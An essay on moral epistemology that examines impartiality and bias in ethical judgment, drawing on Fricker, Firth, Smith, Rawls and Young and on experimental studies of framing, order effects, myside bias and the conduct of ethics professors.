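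Witnesses who do reach an audience may find that it wants only part of what they have to say. In *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855), Douglass recalls that when he began lecturing, a white abolitionist told him to supply the facts and that "we will take care of the philosophy". Douglass wanted to denounce wrongs as well as narrate them. Two white abolitionists also vouched for his *Narrative* in its opening pages.

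Such vouching was meant to overcome what Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), calls testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker's word too little credit. She also describes hermeneutical injustice, in which people cannot make sense of an important part of their experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts for it. This happens most easily to groups that have had little part in shaping the shared vocabulary.

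Her main example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s and left her job after a professor repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left. Wood did not know how to describe what had happened and cited personal reasons, and the office rejected her claim. She later met other women with similar stories, and together with activists they settled on the phrase "sexual harassment".

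Wood was fully acquainted with what had happened to her, but she couldn't put it into words that the official would recognize. An essayist searching the libraries of the time would have had the same difficulty finding those words. Gaile Pohlhaus has since argued that marginalized groups often do have words for their experience, but that others refuse to learn them. Whether the words were missing or ignored, a careful author could survey everything in print about women's working lives and find no mention of one of the main reasons women left their jobs. Once the phrase "sexual harassment" was in general use, the author could state in a single premise what Wood had been unable to write on the form.

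## Impartiality

Someone who knows exactly what it is like to lose a farm may still give the loss less weight when the farm belongs to a stranger. To correct for this, she needs impartiality, which means judging without giving extra weight to herself, her associates or her group.

The word also has a broader sense that has nothing to do with morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes Bernard Gert's definition, on which a person is impartial towards a group in some respect if her actions in that respect are not influenced by which members benefit or suffer. We therefore have to ask towards whom she is impartial and in what respect. A professor can choose between job applicants purely on merit and look after her five children equally well, while caring far more about her children than about the applicants. Impartiality in this sense can even be wrong. If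 a father promises an heirloom to one of his two sons but then tosses a coin to decide who gets it, he is impartial but breaks his promise.

### Three ways to stop a judge taking sides

Firth's ideal observer is disinterested, or "entirely lacking in particular interests". An interest is particular if it attaches to a specific person or thing rather than to a quality that others could share. A disinterested observer could want to save a row of old houses, but not because the observer owned one of them.

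According to the encyclopedia, Firth's observer has no emotions at all, and critics such as Brandt found it implausible to let such an indifferent being define morality. EPFL's list excludes only emotions attached to particular individuals, so the observer could still be distressed that someone is drowning, whoever it is.

Smith's impartial spectator has no stake in the outcome but sympathizes with the people involved. According to *Natural and artificial impartiality*, Smith's spectators are more often real people than imaginary ones. For example, a woman from another valley who has no relatives on either side of a dispute could be one.

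In Rawls's original position, people choose principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance. They want to do well for themselves, and they know how societies and human minds generally work. But none of them knows whether she will be a farmer or a householder, so she cannot choose principles to suit her own place in society.

| | Firth's observer | Smith's spectator | Rawls's chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
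| Stake in the outcome | None | None | Has one but does not know what it is |
| Knowledge | Every non-moral fact | The details of the case | General facts, but not her own place in society |
| Feeling for the people affected | None for particular people as such | Sympathy with each of them | None required |

Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010), in *Whose impartiality?*, compared rough versions of Rawls's choosers, Smith's spectators and ideal observers in a laboratory. In each group, three people received low, medium and high starting amounts (0, 20 and 100 units in the most unequal of the 12 rounds), and someone proposed how to divide a further sum among them. Some participants, representing Rawls's choosers, made proposals for their own group without knowing which starting amount was theirs. Others made proposals for a group they did not belong to and gained nothing from the result. Half of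 these outsiders, representing Smith's spectators, knew whether their own position was low, medium or high. The other half, representing ideal observers, received the same fixed amount in every round.

The outsiders with a fixed amount proposed significantly more equal divisions than either of the other two groups. Attitudes to risk seem to explain why people with a hidden stake were less egalitarian. Rawls's choosers do not know their own attitude to risk, a condition that experimenters cannot reproduce.

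The outsiders who held a position tended to favour others who held the same one, although they had nothing to gain. Similarly, an essayist who owns no property in the threatened city may favour its householders because she owns a house elsewhere. Showing that an author has no stake therefore doesn't show that she is impartial.

### Impartial judgment and impersonal prose

Academic writers often avoid "I" and leave out their personal circumstances, which can make their judgments sound impartial even when they are not. Someone who writes "Districts of lower economic output should absorb excess water" may be trying to save his own street. A farmer can mention her own loss without giving it extra weight, for example by writing, "I love this farm and will hate to lose it, but the water should come here, because the hospital is downstream."

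A general principle can also favour one party without naming anyone. Suppose a town has to save water during a drought. Hugo, who has a swimming pool and a large lawn, uses 1,000 litres a day. His neighbour Ines, who collects rainwater and has no lawn, uses 200. Hugo writes a careful article arguing that every household should reduce its use by 20%. He points out that the rule treats everyone the same and is easy to check. Under his rule he would still have 800 litres a day, and Ines would have 160.

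The philosopher Brad Hooker, whom the encyclopedia cites, distinguishes between applying a rule impartially and assessing its content from an impartial standpoint. The town's officials could apply Hugo's rule impartially, reading every meter and making no exceptions, and it would still favour people who had been using the most water.

We can test the rule's content by exchanging the parties' positions and seeing whether its author would still accept it. Hugo has to imagine having the rain barrels and 160 litres while Ines tops up her pool. He would probably complain that the rule penalizes people who were already saving water. If so, he supports it because of his actual position. He might more easily accept, from either position, a rule that gives every household enough for drinking, cooking and washing before anybody fills a pool.

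The result depends on how fully Hugo imagines himself in Ines's place. Ben-Moshe finds two kinds of sympathy in Smith: imagining how I would feel in your situation, and imagining how you feel in it. Hugo might picture himself in Ines's house for a week and decide that 160 litres is plenty. But if Ines has a sick child whose sheets she washes every day, he needs to imagine her life with her needs, and he may need some of the acquaintance he lacks to do that.

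An author can also fail the test without being partial. A judge who imagines herself in a burglar's place will probably not want to go to prison, but this does not make the sentence unfair. She should ask whether the burglar has a complaint that she would also accept as a judge. R. M. Hare discussed the opposite difficulty. A Nazi so fanatical that he would accept his own death if he turned out to be Jewish passes the test, even though his principle is monstrous.

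### Giving reasons to strangers

An author who argues carefully has to offer premises that her readers can accept, and her own advantage seldom gives them a reason to agree. Hugo might tell his wife that he wants to keep the pool full, but he cannot give this as his reason in an article for the whole town, because other residents have no reason to care about his pool.

This requirement can change what an author proposes as well as how she describes it. Hugo might have liked an exemption for his own house, but he would struggle to find a general principle that supports one. Under the rule he can defend in public, he loses 200 litres a day. Readers can also hold him to that rule later. If the town rations electricity and he objects to equal percentage cuts because his new solar panels mean he already uses very little from the grid, they can quote his article. The political theorist Jon Elster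 called this kind of pressure "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", because even people who only pretend to care about the common good have to moderate their demands.

The constraint is much weaker when several respectable principles are available. Ines can argue for equal shares, a family of eight for shares based on household size, and a market gardener for priority for people who need water for their work. Each can write a careful article and reach the conclusion that suits them. Slaveholders had an enormous material stake in slavery, and their defenders still found general principles to cite.

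As an invented example, suppose that an impartial author can find a presentable principle for her conclusion 95% of the time, and a partial author 80% of the time. Finding such a principle in an essay then gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 in favour of impartiality. On an issue where partial authors could find one only 20% of the time, the ratio would be almost 5.

The constraint is also weaker if all the readers of Hugo's article have pools, because they are unlikely to ask about people who were already saving water.

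### Changing only the pronoun

In 1793, William Godwin imagined a fire in which a rescuer can save either the archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would benefit thousands, or a chambermaid. Godwin thought the rescuer should save Fénelon even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's mother, because he saw nothing in the word "my" that could justify a different choice.

Many philosophers reject his conclusion because they think people may, or even must, give special care to their families. That view can still pass the exchange test. A father who says he may save his own daughter first can accept that any other parent may do the same. A principle that allowed only him to do so would be much harder to defend.

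*Moral intuitions* (Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, 2013) tested whether philosophers judge an act differently when they are the ones doing it. Earlier studies had found that irrelevant details influence ordinary people's moral intuitions, and some philosophers had replied that professionals' intuitions are more reliable.

The first experiment used a story by Bernard Williams in which a traveller in a South American town finds soldiers about to shoot 20 villagers. The captain offers to free 19 of them if the traveller shoots one. Participants read the story with either "you" or "Jim" as the traveller, and said whether the traveller was morally obligated to shoot. The researchers questioned 40 undergraduates and 62 philosophers with doctorates, whom they approached at a conference in 2011.

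In the second experiment, forty-nine philosophers read a version of the runaway trolley case in which either they or a man called John stood at the switch, and said whether diverting the trolley was permissible. The researchers compared their answers with those of undergraduates in a 2008 study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz.

| Participants who answered yes | Version about "you" | Version about Jim or John |
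|---|---|---|
| Obligated to shoot: undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| Obligated to shoot: philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| Permissible to divert the trolley: undergraduates | 65% | 90% |
| Permissible to divert the trolley: philosophers | 89% | 64% |

Philosophers' and other people's answers both varied with the pronoun, but in opposite directions. Tobia and colleagues conclude that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's but are still influenced by the pronoun.

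A defender could say that the pronoun marks a relevant difference, perhaps because philosophers think they would act from better motives than Jim. The researchers reply that this defense needs evidence that many philosophers believe this and that they are right. They also concede that their participants came from all areas of philosophy, so specialists in ethics might do better.

These are small experiments. If equal numbers of philosophers read each version of the first story, about 11 thought they themselves would be obligated to shoot and about three thought Jim would be. Different people read each version, so the results compare groups and do not show that any particular philosopher contradicted herself. They also do not show simple selfishness, since an obligation to kill someone is a burden. Still, if the results hold up, they reveal a difference between judgments about oneself and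 about others that a published argument would usually hide. An author who writes about "Jim" throughout can be consistent on the page, and neither she nor her readers will learn what she would have concluded about herself.

### Ethicists' views and conduct

Ethicists practise giving general reasons more than almost anyone. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) asked 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments about their moral views and conduct. They also sent professors emails that appeared to come from students and recorded who replied. The table combines these results with figures from their review of this research, *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014).

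| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Think a typical professor should give to charity | 91% | 76% | 75% |
| Say they gave at least 3% of their income | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Consider it bad not to answer students' emails consistently | 83% | 83% | 85% |
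| Replied to the test emails | 62% | 59% | 58% |

Ethicists held more demanding views about meat and charity than other professors did, but behaved much like them. They were somewhat more likely to say they ate no mammal meat (27%, against 20% of other philosophers). The researchers promised half the people they contacted that they would donate $10 to charity for each completed survey. Ethicists responded at the same rate with or without the offer (59%), while other philosophers were slightly more likely to respond with it (67% against 59%).

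Across 17 measures, from voting to leaving rubbish behind at conferences, ethicists fell short of the relevant norm 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 31.0% for other philosophers. Ethicists' views also predicted their conduct no better, with an overall correlation of .20, compared with .24 for other philosophers and .16 for other professors.

Some of the evidence about conduct comes from the professors' own reports, which are not always reliable. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), an earlier version of the survey paper, describes 122 professors who received three test emails and said they answered every student's email. Only 31% had answered all three, though some later explained that they had been thinking of students whose names they recognized. Schwitzgebel and Rust caution that the research they review all came from one group. Surveys in German-speaking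 countries and China have since found little difference between ethicists and other professors on most questions of conduct.

An ethicist's failure to live by her own conclusions does not show that her judgment was partial. If she eats beef and concludes that eating beef is wrong, her conclusion counts against her own habits, which is some evidence that she judged impartially and then failed to act on her judgment. But this evidence is weaker if ethicists can publish demanding principles without changing how they live, because even a partial author would then give up little by reaching a demanding conclusion.

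### Whose work philosophers cite

An author can impartially weigh every view she has read and still have read almost nothing by some of the people her principles concern. Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy*, examined 93 articles from 12 leading English-language philosophy journals. These articles cited 3,556 works, 97% of which first appeared in English, and 73% of the articles cited nothing originally in another language. Only one of the 2,166 cited works published since 2000 was not originally in English.

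At 15 such journals, 96% of the 562 editorial board members worked mainly in English-speaking countries, and 67% in the United States. Philosophers who write in Chinese or Spanish, by contrast, cite work from a range of languages. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Unconscious Bias or Deliberate Gatekeeping?* (2021) adds that articles submitted from outside Europe and the English-speaking world are very unlikely to be accepted.

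Schwitzgebel and colleagues do not say whether this insularity is justified. English is the usual language of international scholarship, so a philosopher in Helsinki or Singapore may choose to publish in it. The articles also covered all of philosophy, and someone writing about logic may have little need for work in other languages. The figures are more worrying for moral questions that affect the whole world, such as who should pay for damage from climate change. A body of writing cannot offer a "view from everywhere" if it leaves out what most of the world's moral thinkers have written.

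### Young's objection

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the political theorist Iris Marion Young argues that nobody can reason from a neutral position, since even people who try bring their own history and attachments. Members of a dominant group easily mistake their group's perspective for that of any reasonable person, and hear everyone else as pleading for special treatment. Their claim to be impartial then helps keep them in power, because people who believe they already see every side have little reason to consult anyone else.

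Suppose the managers of a firm are all men whose wives look after the children. They decide to promote "committed employees", meaning people who can stay until eight in the evening. They apply this rule to men and women alike and believe it is neutral. When a mother objects, they think she is asking for an exception, although they built the rule around their own lives.

Kawall discusses related criticisms of the ideal observer by other feminist philosophers. Donna Haraway dismisses such perspectives as "the god-trick of seeing everything from nowhere". Margaret Urban Walker complains that moral philosophers seldom picture a good judge as a close friend, a counsellor or an anthropologist doing fieldwork, though such people are often good at finding out what another person's situation is like.

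The best reply is that Young's objection relies on the ideal it attacks. The managers went wrong by giving their own way of life extra weight, which impartiality forbids. If impartiality were worthless, it would be hard to explain what was wrong with presenting one group's standpoint as everyone's. In terms of Ben-Moshe's distinction between two kinds of spectator, the managers may have satisfied one who shares their circle's assumptions, but not one who takes into account everyone the rule affects.

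Defenders can also deny that impartiality requires people to pretend they have no position. Cynthia Stark, whom Kawall quotes, points out that Firth never tells people to imitate the ideal observer when they reason about particular cases. The managers would probably learn more by talking to the mother than by trying to imagine being omniscient.

Young could accept much of this, because she also recommends discussion among people in different positions. She thinks that having to answer one another's claims can get people to look beyond their own interests without any appeal to a universal point of view. But to tell a fair response from one that merely suits the majority, people in a discussion still seem to need the idea that each person's interests count equally.

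The reply therefore supports impartiality as a standard, but it doesn't restore trust in people who say they have met it. The managers sincerely believed their rule was impartial. They could have written a careful defence of it that answered every objection they could think of and never mentioned themselves. But they could not have discovered that the rule was partial without hearing from someone who had to collect her children at six.

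## Freedom from bias

The managers who promoted people for staying until eight in the evening had something to gain from their rule. Bias can also distort a judgment when nothing is at stake for the person making it. A juror deciding whether a driver was reckless when he hit a cyclist can go wrong in at least three ways:

- Emotional disturbance: the photographs upset her so much that she cannot follow the evidence.
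- Sensitivity to irrelevant features, such as order and wording: she thinks worse of the driver because a witness said that he "smashed into" the bicycle, when "hit" would have described the same event.
- Myside bias: she makes up her mind on the first morning and afterwards notices mainly the testimony that supports her.

The accounts of idealized judgment deal with these biases unevenly.

| Account | Emotional disturbance | Order and wording | Myside bias |
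|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | Rules out emotions tied to particular individuals | Rules them out, because the observer reacts in the same way to the same act | No separate condition, but the observer already knows every fact |
| Cognitive psychotherapy | Rules out artificially induced states | No explicit condition | Requires all the relevant available information, whichever way it points |
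| Full-information advisor | No explicit condition | No explicit condition, but the advisor makes no errors of thought | No separate condition, but the advisor already has full information |
| Reflective equilibrium | Rules out judgments made while frightened or upset | Some lists require judgments to be stable over time | The wide form requires a survey of rival principles and arguments |

Firth, Railton and Rawls do not name myside bias. Firth's observer and Railton's advisor don't need to search for evidence, so they cannot search for it one-sidedly. Real people do have to search, and Rawls's conditions for considered judgments do little to prevent them from searching one-sidedly. A juror with no stake in the verdict may be calm, and also very confident because she has collected reasons for only one side.

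Careful writing is fairly good evidence that its author was calm while writing. Few people can organize a long argument while they are frightened or furious, and revising it usually takes days. But a person can adopt a position in anger and then defend it calmly for years.

### Schooling and the other side

Researchers can measure one-sidedness by asking people to think about a disputed question and counting the reasons they give. Perkins (2019), in *Learning to reason*, describes his 1985 study, which compared first-year and fourth-year students in high school, college and graduate school. The questions allowed plenty of arguments on both sides and required no special knowledge. Students gained only about a tenth of a line of argument per year of education, and they commonly neglected the side they disagreed with. People who had left education years earlier did about as well as students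 with similar schooling.

Perkins then ran twelve experiments between 1983 and 1986 to test whether teaching could do better. In seven of them, he assessed students before and after a course. The table combines the three groups that took a reasoning course he and his colleagues designed. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

| Course | Students | Own-side arguments before | Gain | Other-side arguments before | Gain |
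|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school debate, two semesters | 33 | 2.7 | 1.0* | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Liberal arts college that stressed critical thinking, two semesters | 35 | 2.4 | 0.6* | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Graduate course in educational design, one semester | 27 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| First year of law school, two semesters | 41 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| High school reasoning course, four weeks | 37 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.1* |

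Debaters may have to argue for either side, and their teacher told them to study both. Yet when they thought about a new question, they found one more argument for their own view than before and no more against it. Only the reasoning course, which made students practise finding reasons against their own positions, clearly increased the number of arguments for the other side. Some of that gain could have come from taking the same kind of test twice, but the other groups also took it twice and gained less.

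In another experiment, Perkins tested whether students couldn't think of opposing arguments or didn't look for them. Twenty high school students first gave an average of 3.5 arguments for their own side and 0.7 for the other. An interviewer then pressed them for more reasons, using general questions that contained no hints about the topic. The students added 3.8 arguments for their own side and 4.9 for the other, which raised the other side's share from about 16% to 45%. A written request alone for reasons on both sides helped much less, raising other-side arguments from 0.8 to 2.0 in a separate group of 20.

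The students could therefore have argued much more even-handedly than they did at first. But only three of the 20 students interviewed changed their position. Of the other 17, only five changed how confident they were, and four of those became more confident. A referee who asks an author to discuss objections may have the same effect as the interviewer. The revised article will be more balanced, but the author may weigh the question just as she did before.

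Toplak and Stanovich (2003), in *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task*, report more hopeful evidence about education. They asked 112 undergraduates for arguments on three issues. The students favoured their own side on all three, but those in later years of university did so less, even after the researchers adjusted for age and cognitive ability.

The instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Perkins asked students to write down their thoughts, whereas Toplak and Stanovich asked for arguments both for and against. University may teach students to give opposing arguments when asked without making them much more likely to look for them unasked. Both studies also compared different students at different stages instead of following the same students through a degree. If the most one-sided students tend to drop out, students in later years will look less biased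 even if nobody has changed.

### Essays on an assigned side

Giving more reasons for one side isn't necessarily a fault in an essay, since an author who has reached a conclusion will naturally give more space to the reasons for it. *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation* (Wolfe and Britt, 2008) therefore calls an essay biased only if it leaves out the other side completely. By this standard, an essay that mentions an objection only to rebut it is unbiased.

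Researchers gave 86 students at Miami University a proposal that everyone should take two years of mathematics. Only two students were in favour. The researchers assigned each student to write an essay for or against the proposal, and the students could first read eight short arguments on each side. Half were told to gain a balanced understanding of the issue, and half could read as much or as little as they liked.

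All but one of the students read something from the side they did not have to defend, and on average they opened about seven of that side's eight pages. Even so, 40% of the essays never mentioned the opposing side. Students tended to leave it out when they took notes. Of those whose notes omitted it, 79% also omitted it from their essays, compared with 35% of the others.

Students who argued against their own opinion omitted the other side about as often (43%) as those who argued for it (36%). Wolfe and Britt conclude that the bias in these essays came from mistaken ideas about how to argue rather than attachment to a belief. Students who left out the other side were about twice as likely as the others to mention facts when asked what makes a good argument. They seemed to think that enough facts on one side would prove the case.

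Telling students to read for balance reduced the share of one-sided essays from 50% to 28%. The rate fell from 56% to 11% among students defending the view they held, but stayed at 43% among those defending the unpopular view. In a second experiment with 84 students, a short lesson on answering the opposition had no effect, perhaps because everyone already had a booklet with both sides' arguments open in front of them.

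Published authors know the conventions better. In an earlier study, Wolfe and Britt examined 35 published essays and opinion pieces. All the editorials from *USA Today* mentioned the other side, as did nearly all the longer essays and 70% of the newspaper's shorter opposing pieces. Of the pieces that did, about 80% tried to rebut it, and fewer than 5% conceded a point without a rebuttal.

These results weaken inferences from a text to its author's bias, whether the text is one-sided or answers objections. A student can write a one-sided essay for a position she rejects, so her omissions need not come from a prior belief. A columnist can answer objections because readers expect it, after looking only for objections he could answer. If 95% of fair-minded columnists and 90% of biased ones answer objections, finding an answer in a column gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 in favour of fair-mindedness.

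### Intelligence and skill with numbers

Neither Perkins nor Toplak and Stanovich found that more intelligent people argue less one-sidedly. Among 99 of the college and graduate students in Perkins's experiments, those who scored higher on a short intelligence test gave more arguments for their own side (a correlation of .37) but no more for the other side (−.08). Toplak and Stanovich found no link between cognitive ability and the size of the bias toward one's own side.

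Keith Stanovich and Richard West also studied the bias without asking anyone to argue. They told one group of American students that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in another car, and asked whether the United States should ban it. About 78% said yes. A second group read that an American car, the Ford Explorer, was equally dangerous and that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The more intelligent students showed the same bias as the others.

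Intelligence does help when people are told to put their beliefs aside, as in a logic problem where they must assume that everything people smoke is healthy. People reading about a German car get no such instruction. Most of these studies used university students, whose ability varies less than the general public's, so the studies could have missed a modest benefit of intelligence.

Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed that skill can even make bias worse. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), they asked 1,111 American adults to interpret the results of an invented experiment on a skin cream for rashes. In one version, 223 of the 298 people who used the cream got better (75%), compared with 107 of the 128 who did not (84%). The rash was more likely to improve without the cream, but many people conclude that the cream works because 223 is larger than 107. People who were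 good with numbers were more likely to get this right.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. With this version, numerate people did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues called this motivated numeracy, and suggested that people accept a first impression that suits their politics but use their skill to challenge one that doesn't.

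This explanation is plausible, but Emil Persson and colleagues did not find clear evidence that the political gap grows with numeracy in a preregistered replication published in 2021. A safer conclusion is that ability gives little protection against myside bias unless something prompts people to check their own side. The intelligence an author shows in a moral essay is therefore poor evidence that she looked as hard for reasons against her conclusion as for reasons in its favour.

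### Order effects in philosophers

Irrelevant features can influence a judgment even when the person judging has no side to defend. Philosophers often test principles with pairs of cases, such as two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, someone diverts the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In Push, someone stops it by shoving a person into its path. The Doctrine of the Double Effect explains why Push might be worse than Switch, because it holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing the death as a side effect of saving them.

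Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order in which people read such cases affects their answers. It affected philosophers about as much as other people. It also influenced which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. Of those who read Switch first, 62% accepted the Doctrine of the Double Effect, compared with 46% of those who read Push first.

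Reading Switch first tends to make people approve of diverting the trolley, but they still object to Push. Reading Push first makes them more critical of Switch, so they more often rate the two cases the same. Someone who has just rated the two cases the same has less reason to accept a principle that distinguishes them.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave philosophers a better chance to avoid these effects. The participants were 497 philosophers and 921 other academics, all with graduate degrees. Each read Switch and either Push or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the trolley's path. They rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

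They then read about a disease and a nuclear accident, one described by how many people would be saved and the other by how many would die. In the "saved" version of the disease scenario, the disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme will save 200 of them, while a riskier one has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same choice described by how many would die, with 600 deaths under the safe programme. For the disease and the accident, the table includes only the scenario that each person read first.

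| Participants | Answer | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who read Push | Rated it the same as Switch | Switch first: 24% | Push first: 45% |
| Everyone who read Drop | Rated it the same as Switch | Switch first: 46% | Drop first: 70% |
| Ethics specialists | Rated their two trolley cases the same | Switch first: 26% | Switch second: 56% |
| Other philosophers | Rated their two trolley cases the same | Switch first: 42% | Switch second: 52% |
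| All philosophers | Chose the riskier programme | "Saved": 32% | "Die": 79% |
| Other academics | Chose the riskier programme | "Saved": 43% | "Die": 83% |

The ethics specialists appear to have done worse than their colleagues, but there were only about 100 of them and the difference could be due to chance. Philosophers who said that they knew the cases, were experts on them or already had a stable opinion showed effects no smaller than those of the rest.

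Half of the participants were also told to consider arguments for and against each act and other ways of describing it, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the other participants, but order and wording influenced them just as much. But 98 seconds is short compared with the months someone may spend on an article, so the experiment does not show that prolonged reflection would also fail to reduce these effects.

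The effect on principles was less robust. This time, 59% of philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect, compared with 62% of those who read it second, which is no real difference. Too few of these philosophers had taken part under conditions like those of 2012 for Schwitzgebel and Cushman to make a fair comparison. Reading Push instead of Drop did change philosophers' views on a different principle. After reading Drop, 32% said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming them in a less personal way, but only 22% said so after reading Push. There is therefore good evidence that cases influence judgments, but their influence on principles seems to depend on details that nobody yet understands.

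### Are these considered judgments?

The strong effects of wording would be less troubling if the two descriptions meant different things. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have had as much effect in the second scenario each person read as in the first, but it had less. And experts on framing effects would presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

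Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, raises a different objection, this one to the 2012 study. Philosophers already knew the trolley cases and had probably taught them, so they could have repeated their earlier opinions regardless of the order of the questions. Since the order did affect some of them, Rini suspects that these philosophers reported passing reactions rather than considered judgments. She also proposes that philosophical skill may lie in using intuitions well, for example by discarding the unreliable ones before building a theory.

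This fairly describes what good philosophers try to do. But philosophers in the 2015 study who claimed to have stable opinions were no less affected by the order of the questions than the others, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small advantage. Rini admits that a problem would remain if philosophers could not tell when they had reached a considered judgment. If people can sincerely call an opinion stable when it still depends on the order of the questions, a reader is unlikely to be able to tell from their prose which opinions are stable.

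Some evidence suggests that philosophers resist framing effects better than laypeople in particular cases. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing in moral philosophers and laypeople. In one story, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that draws it towards him, but the shark will kill a fisherman on the way. Participants said whether Carl should make the noise, and the question described the result as either the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed. The difference in wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. In a version of the disease problem, framing affected both groups.

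Horvath and Wiegmann call the philosophers' advantage genuine but admit that nobody could have predicted from the armchair where it would appear. It may also be smaller than it looks, since the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant across all five stories taken together. They acknowledge that correcting for the number of tests would make the shark result non-significant too. They found no effect in either group of presenting an act in the first rather than the third person, which casts some doubt on the earlier results about Jim and John.

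An essay has to present its cases in some order and wording, which its author chooses. Suppose an author describes Push first, asks readers to condemn it, and then argues that Switch is no better. Many will agree partly because they read about Push first. Their agreement may reassure the author, although the same order influenced her own reaction.

### Can other authors correct the bias?

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that myside bias is normal and often useful. According to their argumentative theory, people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. A speaker who wants to persuade has little use for reasons against her own view. She can also begin with weak reasons, because her listeners will tell her which ones fail. Listeners have to be stricter, since believing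 something false may harm them. The theory therefore predicts that people are biased when they produce reasons but better at evaluating other people's.

Mercier and colleagues later tested this by having people solve short logic problems and explain their answers. They then showed participants some of their own explanations as if someone else had written them. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected their own reasons. Discussion also helps with a well-known puzzle about which of four cards a person must turn over to test a rule. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of small groups.

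Most people recognize the answers to these problems once somebody explains them, but moral disputes rarely have such answers. When Stanovich and West asked students to grade arguments about abortion that experts considered about equally good, the students graded arguments for their own side more generously. They also preferred one-sided arguments to two-sided ones. Even if people judge others' reasons better than they produce their own, as the theory says, their judgments may still be biased.

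Exchange between authors works best against one-sided searching. Suppose there are 20 important considerations about a policy, ten on each side. Each author mentions any given consideration on her own side with a probability of 40%, and any given one on the other side with a probability of 10%. A typical essay then contains four reasons for its conclusion and one against it. With five independent authors on each side, the chance that nobody mentions a particular consideration is:

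0.6⁵ × 0.9⁵ = 0.046, or about 5%.

The ten essays together will therefore contain about 19 of the 20 considerations. Ten balanced authors, each with a 25% chance of mentioning any given consideration, would miss slightly more, about 6% (0.75¹⁰). Individual bias doesn't reduce coverage here, because each author searches harder on the side her opponents neglect.

If all ten authors are on the same side, they will find almost every reason for their view but miss about a third of the reasons against it (0.9¹⁰, or 35%). More authors would find more of the reasons against it only if they did not all repeat the same few objections.

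Even when the essays cover every consideration, a reader must weigh them herself. She may read all ten essays, learn of 19 considerations, and still judge those on her own side more leniently, as the students did with the arguments about abortion. Exchanging arguments helps her most if she has not yet taken a side, or if a critic she respects can make her explain why she discounted a reason.

Exchange is less useful against biases that everyone in the discussion shares. If every ethics course teaches Switch before Push, philosophers may come to agree that the two cases differ, and none of them will have an opponent whose reaction shows that the order influenced them. The car experiment shows how a whole group can miss its own bias. An American newspaper could publish a hundred letters for and against banning the dangerous German car without anyone asking what they would think if the car were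 American. A German reader might ask this at once, but she would have to read the newspaper, and its editor would have to print her letter.

### The bias objection to reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium starts from judgments people already hold, so critics worry that it will preserve the biases in them. Peter Singer has argued that many common moral intuitions may be left over from abandoned religious beliefs, or from customs that once helped a group survive. Making such intuitions consistent with one another, and finding principles that fit them, would still leave the prejudices in place.

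The 2012 trolley study illustrates the objection. Philosophers who had read Switch first were more likely to distinguish the two cases, and then more likely to accept the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which justified the distinction. If the order of the cases caused their judgments, they made their views more coherent by extending an error from a judgment to a principle. According to Rini, the other participants did not adjust their view of the Doctrine in this way, which suggests that training in seeing how cases support principles made the difference. The effect failed to replicate in 2015, so the method could go wrong in this way, but there is no reliable estimate of how often it does.

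Defenders reply that wide reflective equilibrium includes background theories, among them psychology. Someone who learns about order effects can reread the cases in the opposite order. If she learns that the words "saved" and "die" influence her, she can write the disease problem both ways before she chooses. Rawls asked for something similar in a 1951 paper, which Rini quotes. He wanted a reasonable person to try to discover her own emotional, intellectual and moral tendencies and allow for them when weighing a question, without assuming that they must eventually determine her answer.

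The 2015 results make this look optimistic, since framing affected how often philosophers who knew about framing effects chose the riskier programme about as much as it did for everyone else. But the reply could hold even if the influence persists. Someone who knows that two lines in an optical illusion are equal still sees one as longer, but can measure them. Likewise, a philosopher who knows about order effects may still feel that Switch is fine whenever she reads it first, but give that feeling less weight.

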